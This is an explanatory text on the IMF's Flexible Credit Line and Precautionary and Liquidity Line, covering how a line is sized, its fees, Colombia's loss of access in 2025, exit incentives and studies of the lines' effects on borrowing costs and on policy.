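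The Flexible Credit Line (FCL) has much easier terms for the borrower than the Precautionary and Liquidity Line (PLL). Countries can use the PLL as a step towards the FCL, as Morocco did, which gives them a reason to fix the weaknesses that kept them out of the FCL.

In 2023 the IMF also adjusted how it assesses public debt for very large PLLs that a country does not plan to draw on. A few directors thought this could be risky and asked for careful monitoring.

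### How large a line can a country have?

The FCL has no fixed cap, but a country cannot choose any amount it likes. IMF staff must describe a plausible bad scenario and estimate how much foreign money the country would lack over about 12 months. They also check whether the country could repay the IMF if it drew the full amount.

Suppose a country has a quota of $2 billion and reserves of $44 billion, equal to 110 percent of the adequacy measure. In the bad scenario:

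- Its exports earn $4 billion less.
- Foreign companies invest $3 billion less.
- Lenders withdraw $8 billion or refuse to renew it.

The country is now $15 billion short. The IMF expects it to use some of its own reserves first, and normally to let them fall below 100 percent of the measure, since this is an extreme event. Drawing them down to 95 percent, or $38 billion, would cover $6 billion of the shortfall. The remaining $9 billion would justify a line of 450 percent of quota.

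If staff instead assumed that reserves could fall to 80 percent, the country would use $12 billion of its own money and need a line of only $3 billion, or 150 percent of quota. That line is a third as large for the same shock. The IMF tells staff to justify any scenario in which a country keeps its reserves well above the minimum. Staff must also consider how quickly reserves would fall, because a sudden drop could itself alarm investors.

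To make the scenarios more comparable over time, staff build an index of outside pressure on each country. Chile's index combines economic growth in the United States and China, the price of copper, volatility in emerging markets and the interest rate on US government debt. Staff should keep the components and their weights the same from one line to the next unless they have a compelling economic reason to change them. Otherwise they could choose whichever index supported the amount the country wanted.

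When the index shows more stress, the scenario should normally be harsher, which tends to support a larger line. Chile's renewal shows that the link is loose. At the mid-term review in August 2025, Chile kept its line at 600 percent of quota because risks abroad were still high (IMF 2025). By June 2026 the index showed more stress than staff had expected at that review, yet Chile asked for a smaller line of 500 percent. The government cited stronger buffers, and the central bank was adding to its reserves. Chile had also committed to reducing the line gradually. The size of an FCL therefore partly reflects what the government wants its request to signal.

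### What the insurance costs

A country pays a commitment fee for each year that it holds the line. The annual rate depends on the size of the line relative to its quota:

- 0.15 percent on the part up to 200 percent of quota
- 0.30 percent on the part between 200 and 600 percent
- 0.60 percent on anything above 600 percent

The country in the example, with a $9 billion line, pays 0.15 percent on the first $4 billion ($6 million) and 0.30 percent on the other $5 billion ($15 million). The total is $21 million a year, or about 0.23 percent of the line.

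The same line would have cost slightly more before the IMF revised its charges in 2024. The two thresholds were then 115 and 575 percent of quota, and the fee would have been about $23.6 million, or 0.26 percent. The thresholds will change again, to 135 and 405 percent, when a planned increase in quotas takes effect, but the fee in dollars should change little because each percentage point of quota will be worth more. Chile's quota had not yet risen when the Board approved its line in August 2026.

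The country could instead hold another $9 billion in reserves. If the government borrowed the money at an interest rate 2 percentage points higher than it earned on safe dollar assets, this would cost $180 million a year, more than eight times the fee. The credit line is the better deal as long as the country can count on having it, but it is less secure than reserves the country owns outright, because the country has to qualify again at each mid-term review and renewal.

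A country that draws the money gets back part of its commitment fee but pays a one-off service charge of 0.5 percent, or $45 million on the full $9 billion. It then pays interest, and a surcharge if it owes the IMF a large amount. The IMF reduced its interest margin and surcharges in 2024.

An SBA borrower pays these same charges, and a country that holds an SBA as a precaution pays the same commitment fee, so qualifying for an FCL does not earn a discount. The Short-term Liquidity Line has a lower fee, 0.08 percent, but the IMF does not refund any of it if the country draws.

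The rising scale gives countries some reason not to hold more insurance than they need. At the current rates, a line of 1,000 percent of quota, the size of Chile's first FCL in 2020, would cost an average of 0.39 percent a year, while Chile's new line costs 0.24 percent. Even the higher rate is small compared with the cost of holding reserves, so a nervous government is unlikely to give up its line because of the fee alone.

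### Who holds a line now

Chile and Morocco are among the countries with FCLs in force in late 2026. Both treat their lines as precautionary, and Chile had drawn nothing by 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Bolivia Secures $1.9 Billion IMF Program Amid Varied Regional Support* (2026).

| Country | Approved | Length | Amount | Share of quota | Approximate fee per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
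| Chile | August 2026 | Two years | $11.8 billion | 500% | $28 million |
| Morocco | 2025 | Two years | $4.5 billion | Close to 400% | $10 million |

The fees are calculated from the current scale and assume that the country draws nothing.

Chile's line has shrunk with each renewal, from 1,000 percent of quota in 2020 to 800 percent in 2022, 600 percent in 2024 and now 500 percent. Peru began with a line of 600 percent in 2020, halved it in 2022 and gave it up in 2024. Poland reduced its line three times before cancelling it in November 2017.

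## What happens when a qualified country's policies get worse?

Colombia held a Flexible Credit Line (FCL) from 2009 until 2025, when it lost access after its budget deteriorated. Potential users of the Contingent Credit Line had feared losing access in this way, which was called the "exit problem". Colombia's experience gives some evidence on whether that fear was justified, and it shows how the IMF closes a line in practice.

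### Colombia's lines and the 2020 drawing

Colombia's last three arrangements were as follows.

| Approved | Amount (SDR) | Share of quota | Drawn (SDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 12,267 million, after an increase | 600% | 3,750 million |
| April 2022 | 7,156 million | 350% | None |
| April 2024 | 6,133.5 million | 300% | None |

Colombia drew about $5.4 billion from its Flexible Credit Line (FCL) in 2020, which helped pay for the government's pandemic budget. This was unusual, since Chile, Mexico, Peru and Poland never drew on their FCLs. The IMF calculated that by mid-2023 countries had drawn only about 1 percent of all the money committed under FCLs and Precautionary and Liquidity Lines. Because Colombia spent the money through its budget, it had to settle whether the central bank or the finance ministry would repay the IMF. The two signed a memorandum about this voluntarily, before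 the IMF made one compulsory in 2023.

By the end of August 2025 Colombia had repaid three-quarters of the drawing, and the last payment was due that December. GlobalSource Partners' *The IMF says "hmmmm"* mentions harsh complaints about the repayments from President Gustavo Petro and many finance ministry officials.

Colombia's record was already mixed when it renewed its credit line in 2022. A failed tax reform had set off protests the year before, and rating agencies had taken away the country's investment-grade status. Because an election was near, the IMF obtained assurances from the leading presidential candidates that they would keep the main policies in place. Gustavo Petro won, and at first the budget improved. Two tax reforms and high commodity prices helped cut the primary deficit from 3.7 percent of GDP in 2021 to 0.3 percent in 2023.

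On 26 April 2024 the Board approved a new two-year line worth about $8.1 billion, although inflation had averaged 11.7 percent in 2023, above the IMF's usual 10 percent limit. Inflation was falling by the time of the approval, and staff can excuse such a breach.

### How the budget slipped

In 2024 Colombia's tax revenue fell short of the budget by almost 4 percent of GDP. According to the IMF's *Colombia 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), the forecasts had been much too optimistic, and the government cut spending too late and by too little. The central government's deficit rose from 4.2 percent of GDP in 2023 to 6.7 percent, 1.1 percentage points above the target the government had set mid-year. Public debt rose from 55.5 to 61.2 percent of GDP. The government also carried unpaid commitments worth 3 percent of GDP into 2025.

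Congress refused to pass the 2025 budget, so Petro issued it by decree, which no president had done since the 1990s. In February the government set a deficit target of 5.1 percent of GDP. The Reuters journalists Campos and Bocanegra reported that the government planned to cut spending by 12 trillion pesos ($2.85 billion), but an independent office thought it needed to save about 46 trillion more to comply with the country's fiscal rule. The finance minister resigned after three months amid clashes over the cuts.

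An IMF team visited Bogotá in February for the Article IV consultation, and further talks followed in early April, but the consultation remained unfinished. On 18 April, IMF staff pointed to the 2024 deficit and the rise in debt, and said the government was still working on the measures it needed to reach its target. GlobalSource Partners thought the IMF did not believe the 5.1 percent target. Such doubt would have been well founded, because in June the government raised the figure to 7.1 percent and suspended the fiscal rule through 2027.

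### How access ended without a vote

Under a two-year FCL, a country cannot draw after the first twelve months until the IMF's Board has completed a mid-term review. The review requires an up-to-date and very positive Article IV consultation. Colombia's consultation was unfinished, so the review could not take place, and the country lost access to the line on 26 April 2025.

The Board therefore never had to vote on whether to remove Colombia. It could not have ended the arrangement anyway, because an FCL ends only when its term expires, the country has drawn the full amount, or the country cancels it. For the next five months, Colombia's line was still legally in force, but Colombia could not use it.

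This is a sensible design. The line stays open only if somebody makes a positive case that the country still qualifies; otherwise, access stops by default. If ending access required a vote to expel the country, directors would be under pressure to avoid offending a member or starting a panic. The Board faced that kind of pressure over Greece in 2010, when it changed its rule to lend. The default also stops access for a country whose review is late for innocent reasons, but the government can usually prevent this by starting the review early.

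An ordinary Stand-By Arrangement (SBA) also requires a country to pass each review to keep drawing funds, but the Board can waive a missed target. There is no equivalent waiver for a country whose policies as a whole are no longer very strong, although staff have some discretion over what counts as very strong.

### What each side said

The IMF (2025) announced the change in a short statement on the day it took effect. It said that Colombia's continued qualification depended on completing the Article IV consultation and then the mid-term review, and did not say that Colombia had failed.

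Colombians read it as a suspension. *IMF tightens the reins on Colombia* (MercoPress, 2025) reports that Petro called the IMF's leaders "vampires". The finance ministry replied more calmly that the consultation was still in progress, that reserves had reached $63.4 billion, and that it would meet the 5.1 percent target. *IMF suspends Colombia's flexible credit line amid fiscal concerns* (Aranguren Hernández, 2025) also quotes Mauricio Cárdenas, a former finance minister, as saying that the country had lost its "spare tyre" at a time of great uncertainty.

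The IMF returned to Bogotá in July, and the Board discussed Colombia on 29 September. Directors praised the central bank, the level of reserves and the fall in poverty. But they agreed that fiscal policy had weakened considerably from the "very strong" standard that an FCL requires, citing repeated overshoots and the suspension of the fiscal rule. They still considered the public debt sustainable over the medium term if the government carried out its planned cuts.

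Colombia's representative at the meeting, Daniel Munévar Sastre, blamed structural constraints. He argued that about 90 percent of spending was fixed by law or existing obligations, and that suspending the rule was a legal and temporary step that avoided a damaging adjustment. He acknowledged that the IMF's report no longer contained the words "very strong" and asked the IMF to explain the consequences properly to the public.

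Both accounts can be right, since a government may have little room to cut spending and also have budgeted for revenue that was never likely to arrive. The cause matters less for prequalification than it would under an SBA, because the IMF is judging whether it can safely lend a large sum without conditions. A rigid budget makes a country a riskier borrower on those terms, whoever is to blame.

Colombia cancelled the line on 1 October 2025, two days after the Board meeting. The central bank, Banco de la República, explained in *Cancellation of the Flexible Credit Line with the International Monetary Fund* (2025) that the suspension would otherwise have lasted until the arrangement expired in April 2026. Colombia had little reason to keep a line it could not use, and the IMF (2025) noted that it would refund commitment fees on cancellation.

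### Twelve months without a check

The IMF checks whether a country still qualifies only once a year. Between 26 April 2024 and 25 April 2025, Colombia could have drawn the whole $8.1 billion at any time, even though its deficit was growing for much of that period and IMF staff had discussed the poor 2024 results in Bogotá in February 2025. Under its rules, the IMF does not challenge a country's statement that it needs the money.

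Under the rules, a country keeps this right even if the Board refuses to enlarge its credit line. If Colombia had asked for a larger line in January 2025, the Board would have had to confirm that the country still qualified, and might have refused. Colombia would still have had the right to draw the original amount until April.

A government that expects to fail its mid-term review therefore has a reason to draw the full amount just before it, because doing so ends the arrangement and the review never takes place. The country would still have to repay the money, but the IMF could not attach conditions to it afterwards. King Lear's dilemma, in which a lender loses influence once it has handed over the money, would be at its worst here because the lender would no longer trust the borrower.

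Colombia did not do this. Scotiabank's *Colombia*, written two days after access stopped, doubted that the government had been considering using the line. The government had ample reserves and could still borrow from investors, who might have taken a sudden drawing as a sign of panic. Petro was also unlikely to seek another IMF loan. These reasons would be weaker for a government running out of other lenders, which is the kind of government the IMF should worry about.

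In 2023 the IMF introduced Board briefings on policy changes, mainly for cases where a new government changes course soon after the Board has approved a credit line. A briefing warns directors early but does not let them stop a drawing. It also suits a sudden change better than a case like Colombia's, where the budget worsened gradually under a president who had been in office since 2022.

The IMF could shorten the gap by returning to the six-month checks of the original 12-month FCL. It could also hold back part of the money until staff confirmed that the country still qualified. But every extra check makes the insurance less certain, which was one of the objections to the Contingent Credit Line. The annual check seems a reasonable compromise for the IMF, because there have been so few drawings and its borrowers nearly always repay. A lender that expected to lose its money when a borrower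 that no longer qualified drew on the line would want more frequent checks.

### Did investors panic?

Colombia's borrowing costs rose a lot in 2024 and 2025, but most of the measurable rise came before the line closed. Campos and Bocanegra reported that the spread on its bonds over comparable US debt had widened by about one percentage point in a year, to nearly four points. Chile and Peru had done much better. In mid-April 2025, before the IMF's announcement, Colombia sold $3.8 billion of dollar bonds and paid 7.5 percent on the five-year debt and 8.75 percent on the ten-year debt. The spread was close to one percentage point higher than in a similar sale the previous October.

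Aranguren Hernández wrote, without giving figures, that the announcement made Colombian bonds fall sharply. By the end of June, Colombia's spread was nearly 200 basis points above the level in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru. That gap includes the effect of the suspended fiscal rule, which was probably bigger news than the announcement.

IMF staff compared Colombia's spreads from late 2010 to mid-2025 with those of a "synthetic" Colombia, a weighted mix of Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Peru and South Africa. The two moved together until late 2020. Colombia's spread then rose and stayed high after the rating downgrades. The gap shrank in 2023 and early 2024, while the budget was improving, and then widened again. This fits the view that investors were reacting to the deficit and did not need a signal from the IMF. But quarterly data cannot separate the effect of losing the credit line in April from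 the effects of the fiscal news in June or that spring's worries about world trade.

There was no run on the peso, although José Ignacio López, president of a Colombian association of financial institutions, had predicted that the effect would be clearest in the currency. The peso had weakened in the second half of 2024, when the dollar was strong and oil prices were falling. By late September 2025, according to Munévar Sastre, it had been rising for some months as the dollar weakened. It might have risen further with the line in place.

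The IMF's analysis ends before the cancellation in October. The cancellation gave investors little new information, because the line had been unusable for five months and the Board had just published its view of fiscal policy.

Over these months Colombia did not have the crisis that officials had feared for countries that lost a line. It sold €4.1 billion of bonds in September 2025. Its economy grew faster than in 2024, and its reserves rose from $61.9 billion at the end of 2024 to $65.5 billion at the time of the cancellation. Losing the line may have raised Colombia's interest rates somewhat, but nobody has separated that effect from the effect of the deficit.

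### How far one case can go

Colombia's reserves were comfortable even without the IMF credit line it lost. In June 2025 they stood at 131 percent of the IMF's adequacy measure. The line would have added about 16 points, bringing the country's total protection to roughly 147 percent.

This is partly because the entry test admits only countries with comfortable reserves. A country that later fails the test because of its budget will often still have those reserves. But a country could also fail because its reserves had fallen, and it would then lose the line when it needed it most. Colombia's experience provides very little evidence about that case.

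Investors also had plenty of warning, because the deficit figures were public and the rating agencies had been downgrading Colombia since 2021. The exit problem should be worst when the IMF sees trouble before the market does and reveals it by removing a country. In Colombia's case, the IMF confirmed what investors already believed. Its cautious wording may also have helped, because it spread the bad news over five months and left open the possibility that Colombia would pass.

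There may be other cases we cannot see, because a government that expects to lose access can cancel its line early or let it expire, and give a more flattering reason. The countries that lose access publicly would then be the ones that misjudged their chances or did not mind the publicity.

### Leaving while still in good standing

The IMF would prefer countries to give up the FCL before their policies get worse. It created the FCL for well-run countries caught up in crises that began elsewhere, and expected them to leave when the danger passed. The danger has never passed for long, because of a debt crisis in Europe, a pandemic and a war in Ukraine. The IMF therefore sets no deadline for exit and lets the timing depend on global conditions.

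A country that applies for a large line should use its exit plan to say that it expects to leave when external risks fall, describe any steps it is taking to become more resilient, and indicate when it would ask for a smaller line. The mid-term review then updates the assessment of risks.

Mexico shows how slowly a country can wind down its FCL. In 2017 it had a line of 700 percent of quota, and it began to plan its exit at the mid-term review of that arrangement. It cut the line to 500 percent in 2019, then paused in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2021 it cut the line to 400 percent and intended to reach 300 percent at the next mid-term review. By that review, in 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine and interest rates were rising, so Mexico paused again. It still had a large line thirteen years after its first FCL. Each pause had a plausible reason, but a country that waits for global risks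 to subside before it exits may keep its line indefinitely.

Poland cancelled its credit line in 2017 after three reductions, so investors had little reason to be surprised. The cancellation did not depend on a negative finding by the IMF. Peru also left in stages, as it said in 2022 that it hoped to do. These departures help other countries with credit lines, because if healthy countries regularly give theirs up, doing so is not in itself a bad sign.

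Colombia had been on the same path, from 600 percent of quota to 350 and then 300. If it had left in April 2024, when its budget looked better than it had for years, it would have avoided the embarrassment of 2025 but given up a year of insurance it was entitled to. Few people could have known in 2024 which would matter more.

In October 2023 the IMF stopped requiring exit plans for precautionary lines of up to 200 percent of quota. Anything a country owes from an earlier FCL counts towards that threshold, so a country that owes 50 percent of its quota must provide a plan if its new line exceeds 150 percent. Staff argued that a small, dependable line would make countries less tempted to build up expensive reserves. The IMF also made it quicker to enlarge a line in a crisis, so that countries would feel less need to keep a large one all the time. A few directors were not convinced, because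 they thought countries should eventually build enough protection of their own.

As a side effect of the change, a country that keeps a small line indefinitely has to requalify every year or two, and over several decades it is quite likely to fail at least once, though the loss would be smaller. The IMF seems to have accepted more frequent failures in return for less damage from each, which is probably the right choice if Colombia's experience is typical.

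### Why the IMF rejected fees that rise with time

Another way to encourage exit is to charge more the longer a country stays. Large unused lines tie up money that the IMF could commit elsewhere, and they oblige the countries that finance the IMF to keep funds in liquid, low-yielding assets. In 2017 most directors worried about countries holding large lines for years, and many saw merit in a time-based fee. Others thought exit should depend only on risks, and the Board did not adopt the fee.

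Staff looked at the idea again in 2023. Under the version they examined, a country would pay an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year on the part of its line above 575 percent of quota, once it had stayed above that level for two years. The 2017 proposal had set the period at four years, but no country had stayed above the threshold for more than three and a half. The two-year count would restart if the line stayed below the threshold for a full year.

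The effect would have been small. Chile had the largest line at the time, at 800 percent of quota, and its average fee would have risen from 0.36 to 0.42 percent a year. The IMF must also charge all members on the same basis, so countries with large ordinary loans could have had to pay the higher fee too if their programmes had stalled and left money undrawn. Staff recommended against the higher fee, mainly because it would push countries out after a fixed time even if the risks they faced had not fallen.

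A fee high enough to change a government's mind would also cost a country with excellent policies as much as one whose policies were slipping. The country with slipping policies might be more willing to pay, since it would have more use for the insurance. The proposed fee would not have applied to Colombia's last line, which was too small at 300 percent of quota.

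## Do prequalified lines calm markets and improve policy?

Colombia did not have a crisis when it lost its Flexible Credit Line (FCL), but this is weak evidence about how much the line had helped while it was open. The IMF expects prequalified lines to reassure investors and to encourage governments to keep their policies sound. Economists have studied the effect on investors several times, with fairly encouraging results, but have hardly tested the effect on policy.

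### Spreads after an announcement

If investors value a credit line, the country's sovereign spread should fall when they learn about it. Lisi (2022), in *IMF’s Precautionary Lending Instruments*, tested this on seven new lines (five FCLs and two Precautionary and Liquidity Lines, or PLLs). He used an event study, which measures how a price moves around the date of some news. Gallego, Garrido and Hernando (2022), in *IMF Precautionary Facilities and Their Use in Latin America*, a paper for Spain's central bank, record when each line began and how large it was.

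| When | Countries | Line | Size, as a share of quota | Markets at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Mexico, Poland, Colombia | FCL | 1,000%, 1,000%, 900% | Recovering from the financial crisis |
| August 2012 | Morocco | PLL | 400%, rising to 700% | European debt crisis starting to ease |
| May 2020 | Chile, Peru | FCL | 1,000%, 600% | Recovering from the first shock of the pandemic |
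| January 2021 | Panama | PLL | 250%, rising to 500% | Pandemic pressures mostly over |

Lisi used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in one country with the change elsewhere, because a simple event study could mistake a general improvement in markets for an effect of the line. Suppose a country's spread falls from 400 to 330 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after it announces a line, while spreads in similar countries fall from 400 to 350. The estimated effect is the extra fall of 20 basis points. Lisi also controlled for stock market volatility, oil prices and US interest rates.

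The IMF reports that, by this method, spreads fell by 17 to 24 basis points within seven trading days of an announcement and by more than 70 on average within 30. The effect was stronger for FCLs than for PLLs.

The larger figure is harder to interpret. Investors can react to a public announcement within a day or two, while a lot of other news arrives over 30 trading days, so the estimate is more likely to include part of a general recovery. Some of the later fall may still be due to the line, since the Board's formal approval can come weeks after a country announces its interest.

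The seven announcements amount to only about four separate tests, because five of them came in two short periods when markets were recovering from a panic. Lisi's controls remove the average effect of a recovery, but not the extra effect on countries that are especially sensitive to it. For example, Mexico depends heavily on the US economy, so good news from the United States could reduce its spread more than most other countries' spreads. Mexico also obtained a swap line from the US Federal Reserve and more money from development banks around the time of its first FCL. Poland borrowed more from the World Bank and asked the European Central Bank for a swap line.

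Countries also tend to ask for insurance when their spreads are unusually high, and an unusually high spread is likely to fall anyway. Panama took its line after the worst had passed, and investors hardly reacted. Insurance may be worth most in a panic, or a general recovery may have brought spreads down in the other six cases while the lines contributed little.

Lisi checked his results with synthetic controls, the method IMF staff used for Colombia, and treated any gap that opened after an announcement as the announcement's effect. The check broadly confirmed the fall in spreads, particularly for FCLs. Kuruc (2018), in *Are IMF Rescue Packages Effective?*, used the same approach to study ordinary IMF loans in financial crises. A synthetic control imitates a country's sensitivity to world markets better than a simple average does, but it cannot account for events that affected only that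 country in the same weeks, such as a new swap line.

IMF staff had reached similar conclusions before. In their 2011 review, they found that spreads fell after countries announced new FCLs. In 2014, they compared many countries and found that new lines were associated with higher capital inflows and lower spreads.

### Lines already open when a shock arrived

A fairer test is how countries fare in a crisis that starts after they obtain a line, because they cannot have timed their application to match the recovery. In 2013 the Federal Reserve alarmed investors in emerging markets by announcing that it would reduce its bond purchases. The IMF's 2014 review found that spreads then rose less in countries with an FCL or PLL than in other emerging economies.

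Lisi made a similar comparison for the pandemic, using data from the second quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2020. After he controlled for budgets, current accounts, reserves, public debt and political risk, spreads were about 7 percent lower in the five countries with a line than in other emerging economies. At that rate, a government that would otherwise have paid 4 percentage points more than the United States would have paid about 3.7 points more.

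The pandemic is a clearer test of prequalified lines for Colombia, Mexico and Morocco, which already had them, than for Chile and Peru, which obtained theirs in May 2020. Even for the first three, investors may have had reasons for confidence that don't show up in debt and reserve figures, such as a long record of competent central banking.

Drawing on a credit line could undo its benefit if investors took it as a sign of distress. Colombia and Morocco drew in 2020, and their average spreads fell by 7 and 9 basis points, respectively, over the next 30 trading days. Neither change was statistically significant, and Lisi warns that the sample is very small. Governments everywhere were borrowing to pay for the pandemic, so a drawing was probably less alarming than it would be in an ordinary year. North Macedonia drew 286 percent of its quota in 2011, two months after obtaining a forerunner of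 the PLL. Gallego and colleagues think markets did not treat that drawing as a sign of serious weakness either.

### Who takes an FCL?

In *The IMF and precautionary lending*, a working paper for Belgium's central bank, Essers and Ide (2017) studied why countries took the FCL and how it affected them. Only Mexico, Colombia and Poland had one at the time. They first used a probit model, which estimates how a country's characteristics affect its probability of taking a line. Countries were more likely to take one if their currencies had been under greater pressure before the FCL existed, if they had lower spreads and inflation, if they bought a larger share of US exports, and if they were more willing to make political concessions to the United States.

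Joyce (2017) points out in *The IMF's Flexible Credit Line* that pressure on a currency normally comes with rising spreads, and often with inflation. A country worried enough to want the credit line therefore rarely looks sound enough to get it, which may help explain why so few have applied.

Essers and Ide used synthetic controls to estimate the benefits of prequalified lines and found "some but not spectacular" effects on spreads and capital inflows. They agree with the IMF's reviews about the direction of both effects but are more cautious about their size. They conclude that countries have no good reason to fear a bad reaction from markets.

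The link with US interests could put off governments that do not want to look dependent on Washington. It also suggests another explanation for lower spreads, since investors might take an FCL as a sign that the United States would help in a crisis. With only three users, the data cannot separate this explanation from the economic ones, and Mexico's close trade with the United States could by itself account for much of the link with US interests.

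Voters and politicians may attach stigma to a prequalified line even if markets do not. Using a model of a small euro area economy, Mimir and Onder (2025) estimate the perceived political harm from this stigma and find that it could be substantial. If so, lower spreads alone would not persuade a government to apply.

### Comparing similar countries

The IMF approves the FCL only for countries with strong policies, so FCL holders would probably pay less to borrow than most emerging economies even without it. This is an example of selection bias, in which the recipients of a treatment differed from the rest to begin with. Researchers have tried several ways of removing this bias.

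Maurini (2020), in *IMF programmes and stigma in Emerging Markets Economies*, used monthly data for 29 countries from 1997 to 2017. She matched each month in which a country had an IMF arrangement with months in which other countries had none but were estimated to be about as likely to have one, given their political, financial and economic risk ratings and conditions in world markets. Spreads were lower than in the matched months for countries with an FCL or PLL, and about 180 basis points higher for those with an ordinary programme, such as a Stand-By Arrangement (SBA).

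Matching works only if the ratings capture everything that affects both a country's spread and its dealings with the IMF. If the ratings miss something, one would expect results like Maurini's, because weak countries take ordinary loans and strong ones qualify for an FCL. The results therefore add only a little to the case that the line itself lowers spreads.

Gallego and colleagues compared FCL holders with five countries that had similar credit ratings (Bulgaria, Hungary, Indonesia, Thailand and Uruguay), using quarterly data from 2001 to early 2022. Excluding Poland, they found that holding an FCL was associated with a spread 45 basis points lower. When they included Poland, the effect fell to 18 basis points and was no longer statistically significant. They explain that Poland's spread rose sharply in late 2011, during the European debt crisis. That is a poor reason to prefer the estimate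 without Poland, since the IMF designed the FCL to protect countries from crises that begin elsewhere.

Gallego and colleagues also asked whether being strong enough to qualify for a line is enough to lower spreads. In the five countries without a line, spreads were about 24 basis points lower after the FCL became available, with a margin of error from 54 points lower to 6 higher. Gallego and colleagues conclude that the mere possibility of a line does not help, but they had not established that all five countries would have qualified. The range for countries that held a line was 24 to 66 points lower, which overlaps a good deal with the range for countries without one, so the data cannot really show that having a line is better than being able to get one.

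Chahine, Panizza and Suedekum, in *IMF programs and borrowing costs does size matter?* (2025), avoid part of this problem by comparing each country with itself. They collected 408 bonds that governments sold in the six months before or after the IMF approved an arrangement, and compared their coupons, the interest rates fixed when a bond is issued. A country's lasting strengths and weaknesses affect its bonds both before and after approval, so they cancel out in the comparison.

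Chahine and colleagues found that, after controlling for the length of the bonds and world conditions, coupons were about 50 basis points lower after the IMF approved a prequalified line and about 100 lower after it approved an ordinary loan. Without these controls, average coupons rose slightly after approval of a prequalified line, from 3.1 to 3.5 percent, but governments were also selling longer-term bonds, which usually carry higher rates.

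The estimate for prequalified lines is fragile, however. It comes from only six countries and ranges from 3 to 127 basis points across the paper's specifications. When Chahine and colleagues allow for differences between individual arrangements as well as between countries, the effect is not statistically significant. But they found no significant change in coupons in a placebo test on similar countries without an arrangement, which makes a general fall in borrowing costs a less likely explanation.

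Renewals also complicate the comparison. Of the 25 FCLs the IMF had approved by February 2022, 20 were renewals, and the sample includes nearly all of them. A country renewing its line generally still had the old one when it sold the "before" bonds. For these countries, the comparison measures the effect of renewing a line, which could be much smaller than the effect of getting a first one.

For ordinary loans, Maurini reaches the opposite result from Chahine and colleagues, which shows how much the choice of comparison matters. By the time a country asks for an ordinary loan, its spread has usually risen. The loan therefore seems to go with high borrowing costs when the country is compared with calmer ones, but seems to bring relief when the country is compared with its own position just before approval. Chahine and colleagues were also limited to studying countries that could still sell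 bonds, which excluded more than 60 percent of ordinary arrangements.

Together, the studies make it likely that a new line lowers borrowing costs a little, probably by some tens of basis points, at least when markets are nervous. That could still be enough to pay for the line. The $9 billion FCL in the earlier example cost $21 million a year. A reduction of 45 basis points would cover that fee if the country issued $4.7 billion of new debt, while a reduction of 18 basis points would require about $11.7 billion.

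### Money or approval?

A line could reassure investors because the money is available, or because the IMF's approval gives them new information about the country. If the money mattered most, larger lines should reduce borrowing costs more. Chahine and colleagues found this pattern for ordinary loans, where each additional 1 percent of GDP lowered coupons by about another 100 basis points. But for prequalified lines, coupons fell significantly when the line was worth up to about 6 percent of GDP, and not when it was much larger. They suggest that a large line may create uncertainty because the government knows more than investors do. Potential users of the Contingent Credit Line worried that simply applying would have the same effect.

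Market reactions to cuts in credit lines are consistent with this. The IMF found in its 2017 review that reactions were only muted when countries reduced their lines. Gallego and colleagues report no abrupt reactions to later reductions, including Peru's. Investors also do not appear to have penalised Chile when it switched to the Short-term Liquidity Line and then back again in 2022.

Investors may care more about whether a country still has the IMF's approval than about the size of its credit line. But countries mostly chose to reduce their lines when risks were falling, and the same cuts during a panic could have gone worse.

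The money itself should matter more once a country is in distress. In Mimir and Onder's model, fitted to Portugal, a country under stress can draw on lines worth 10 percent of GDP. If it uses them in full, its spread falls by 120 basis points and its risk of default halves. The model assumes that the country always repays these lines and can delay the start of repayment. The modeled situation is much more serious than that of most FCL holders.

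### Did countries reform in order to qualify?

In its 2023 review, the IMF argues that its precautionary lines encourage countries to adapt their policies and institutions to meet the entry criteria. It does not test this claim, and the available cases provide only limited support.

Mexico, Poland and Colombia joined too quickly to have changed their policies much in order to qualify. Colombia's first FCL began on 11 May 2009, seven weeks after the IMF created the instrument. The IMF was rewarding policies that these countries had adopted for other reasons.

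It is hard to credit the FCL with improvements in countries' statistics, even though these might seem the easiest reform for a prequalified line to encourage, because a government can publish more data much faster than it can reduce its debt. The IMF had already required countries to meet data standards for the Contingent Credit Line in 1999, and a government that borrows from foreign investors has its own reasons to publish reliable figures.

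The evidence that prequalified lines encourage fiscal rules is no stronger. None of the nine entry criteria requires such a rule, and Colombia suspended its own while its FCL review was overdue. The prospect of regaining access to the line evidently did not prevent this.

Morocco is the most promising example. Starting in 2012, it obtained four PLLs, each smaller than the one before, from up to 700 percent of its quota for the first to 240 percent for the last. Gallego and colleagues attribute the reductions to reforms and to lower risks in the country's budget and external finances. Morocco drew the last line in full during the pandemic, repaid 30 percent early, and qualified for an FCL in 2023.

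Morocco moved from PLLs to an FCL, as the IMF would like countries to do, but we do not know how much the prospect of an FCL contributed to its reforms. Morocco may have reformed because of the ex post conditions in its PLLs, or because its government wanted the reforms anyway.

Other PLL users have followed different paths. North Macedonia got its first prequalified line in 2011, but in 2023 it was still using a PLL and had not moved up to an FCL. In 2016 Jamaica had an ordinary SBA, with ex post conditions, worth 11.6 percent of its GDP. By 2023 it had improved enough to qualify for a PLL. If the SBA helped it to qualify, this would be a success for ordinary conditionality as much as for prequalification.

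A proper test would use the core indicators to check whether countries that missed only one threshold for qualifying later improved faster on that measure than countries that missed several. There is no good study of this. Even a careful one might find little difference, because most countries that could qualify do not want a line. That result would suggest that the reward is too small to change policy, but it would not show whether a larger reward could.

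### Did governments relax once they had a line?

The need to requalify should discourage a government from letting its policies slip, but being insured could make it less careful.

Most holders do not seem to have become reckless. Gallego and colleagues note that none of the eight countries that had used these lines by 2022 had suffered significant balance-of-payments difficulties since. Poland improved its budget and built up its reserves before it gave up its FCL, but Colombia's budget deteriorated badly while it still had access to the full amount of its line.

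We cannot know from these examples what the same governments would have done without a line. The IMF chose countries that had already managed their economies well for years, so we would expect most of them to continue doing so even without one. A fair test would compare them with equally strong countries that did not take a line, and measure budgets and reserves rather than borrowing costs. No good test of this kind exists for the FCL or the PLL.

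It is also hard to say what would count as evidence of moral hazard. During the pandemic, officials told the IMF that their lines had given them more room to support the economy. Larger deficits in those countries could mean that insurance had made governments careless, or that they were responding sensibly to a severe recession. Similarly, a country that holds fewer reserves because it has a line may be avoiding an unnecessary cost or taking an unwise risk. To tell the difference, researchers would have to look at what governments did in good years.

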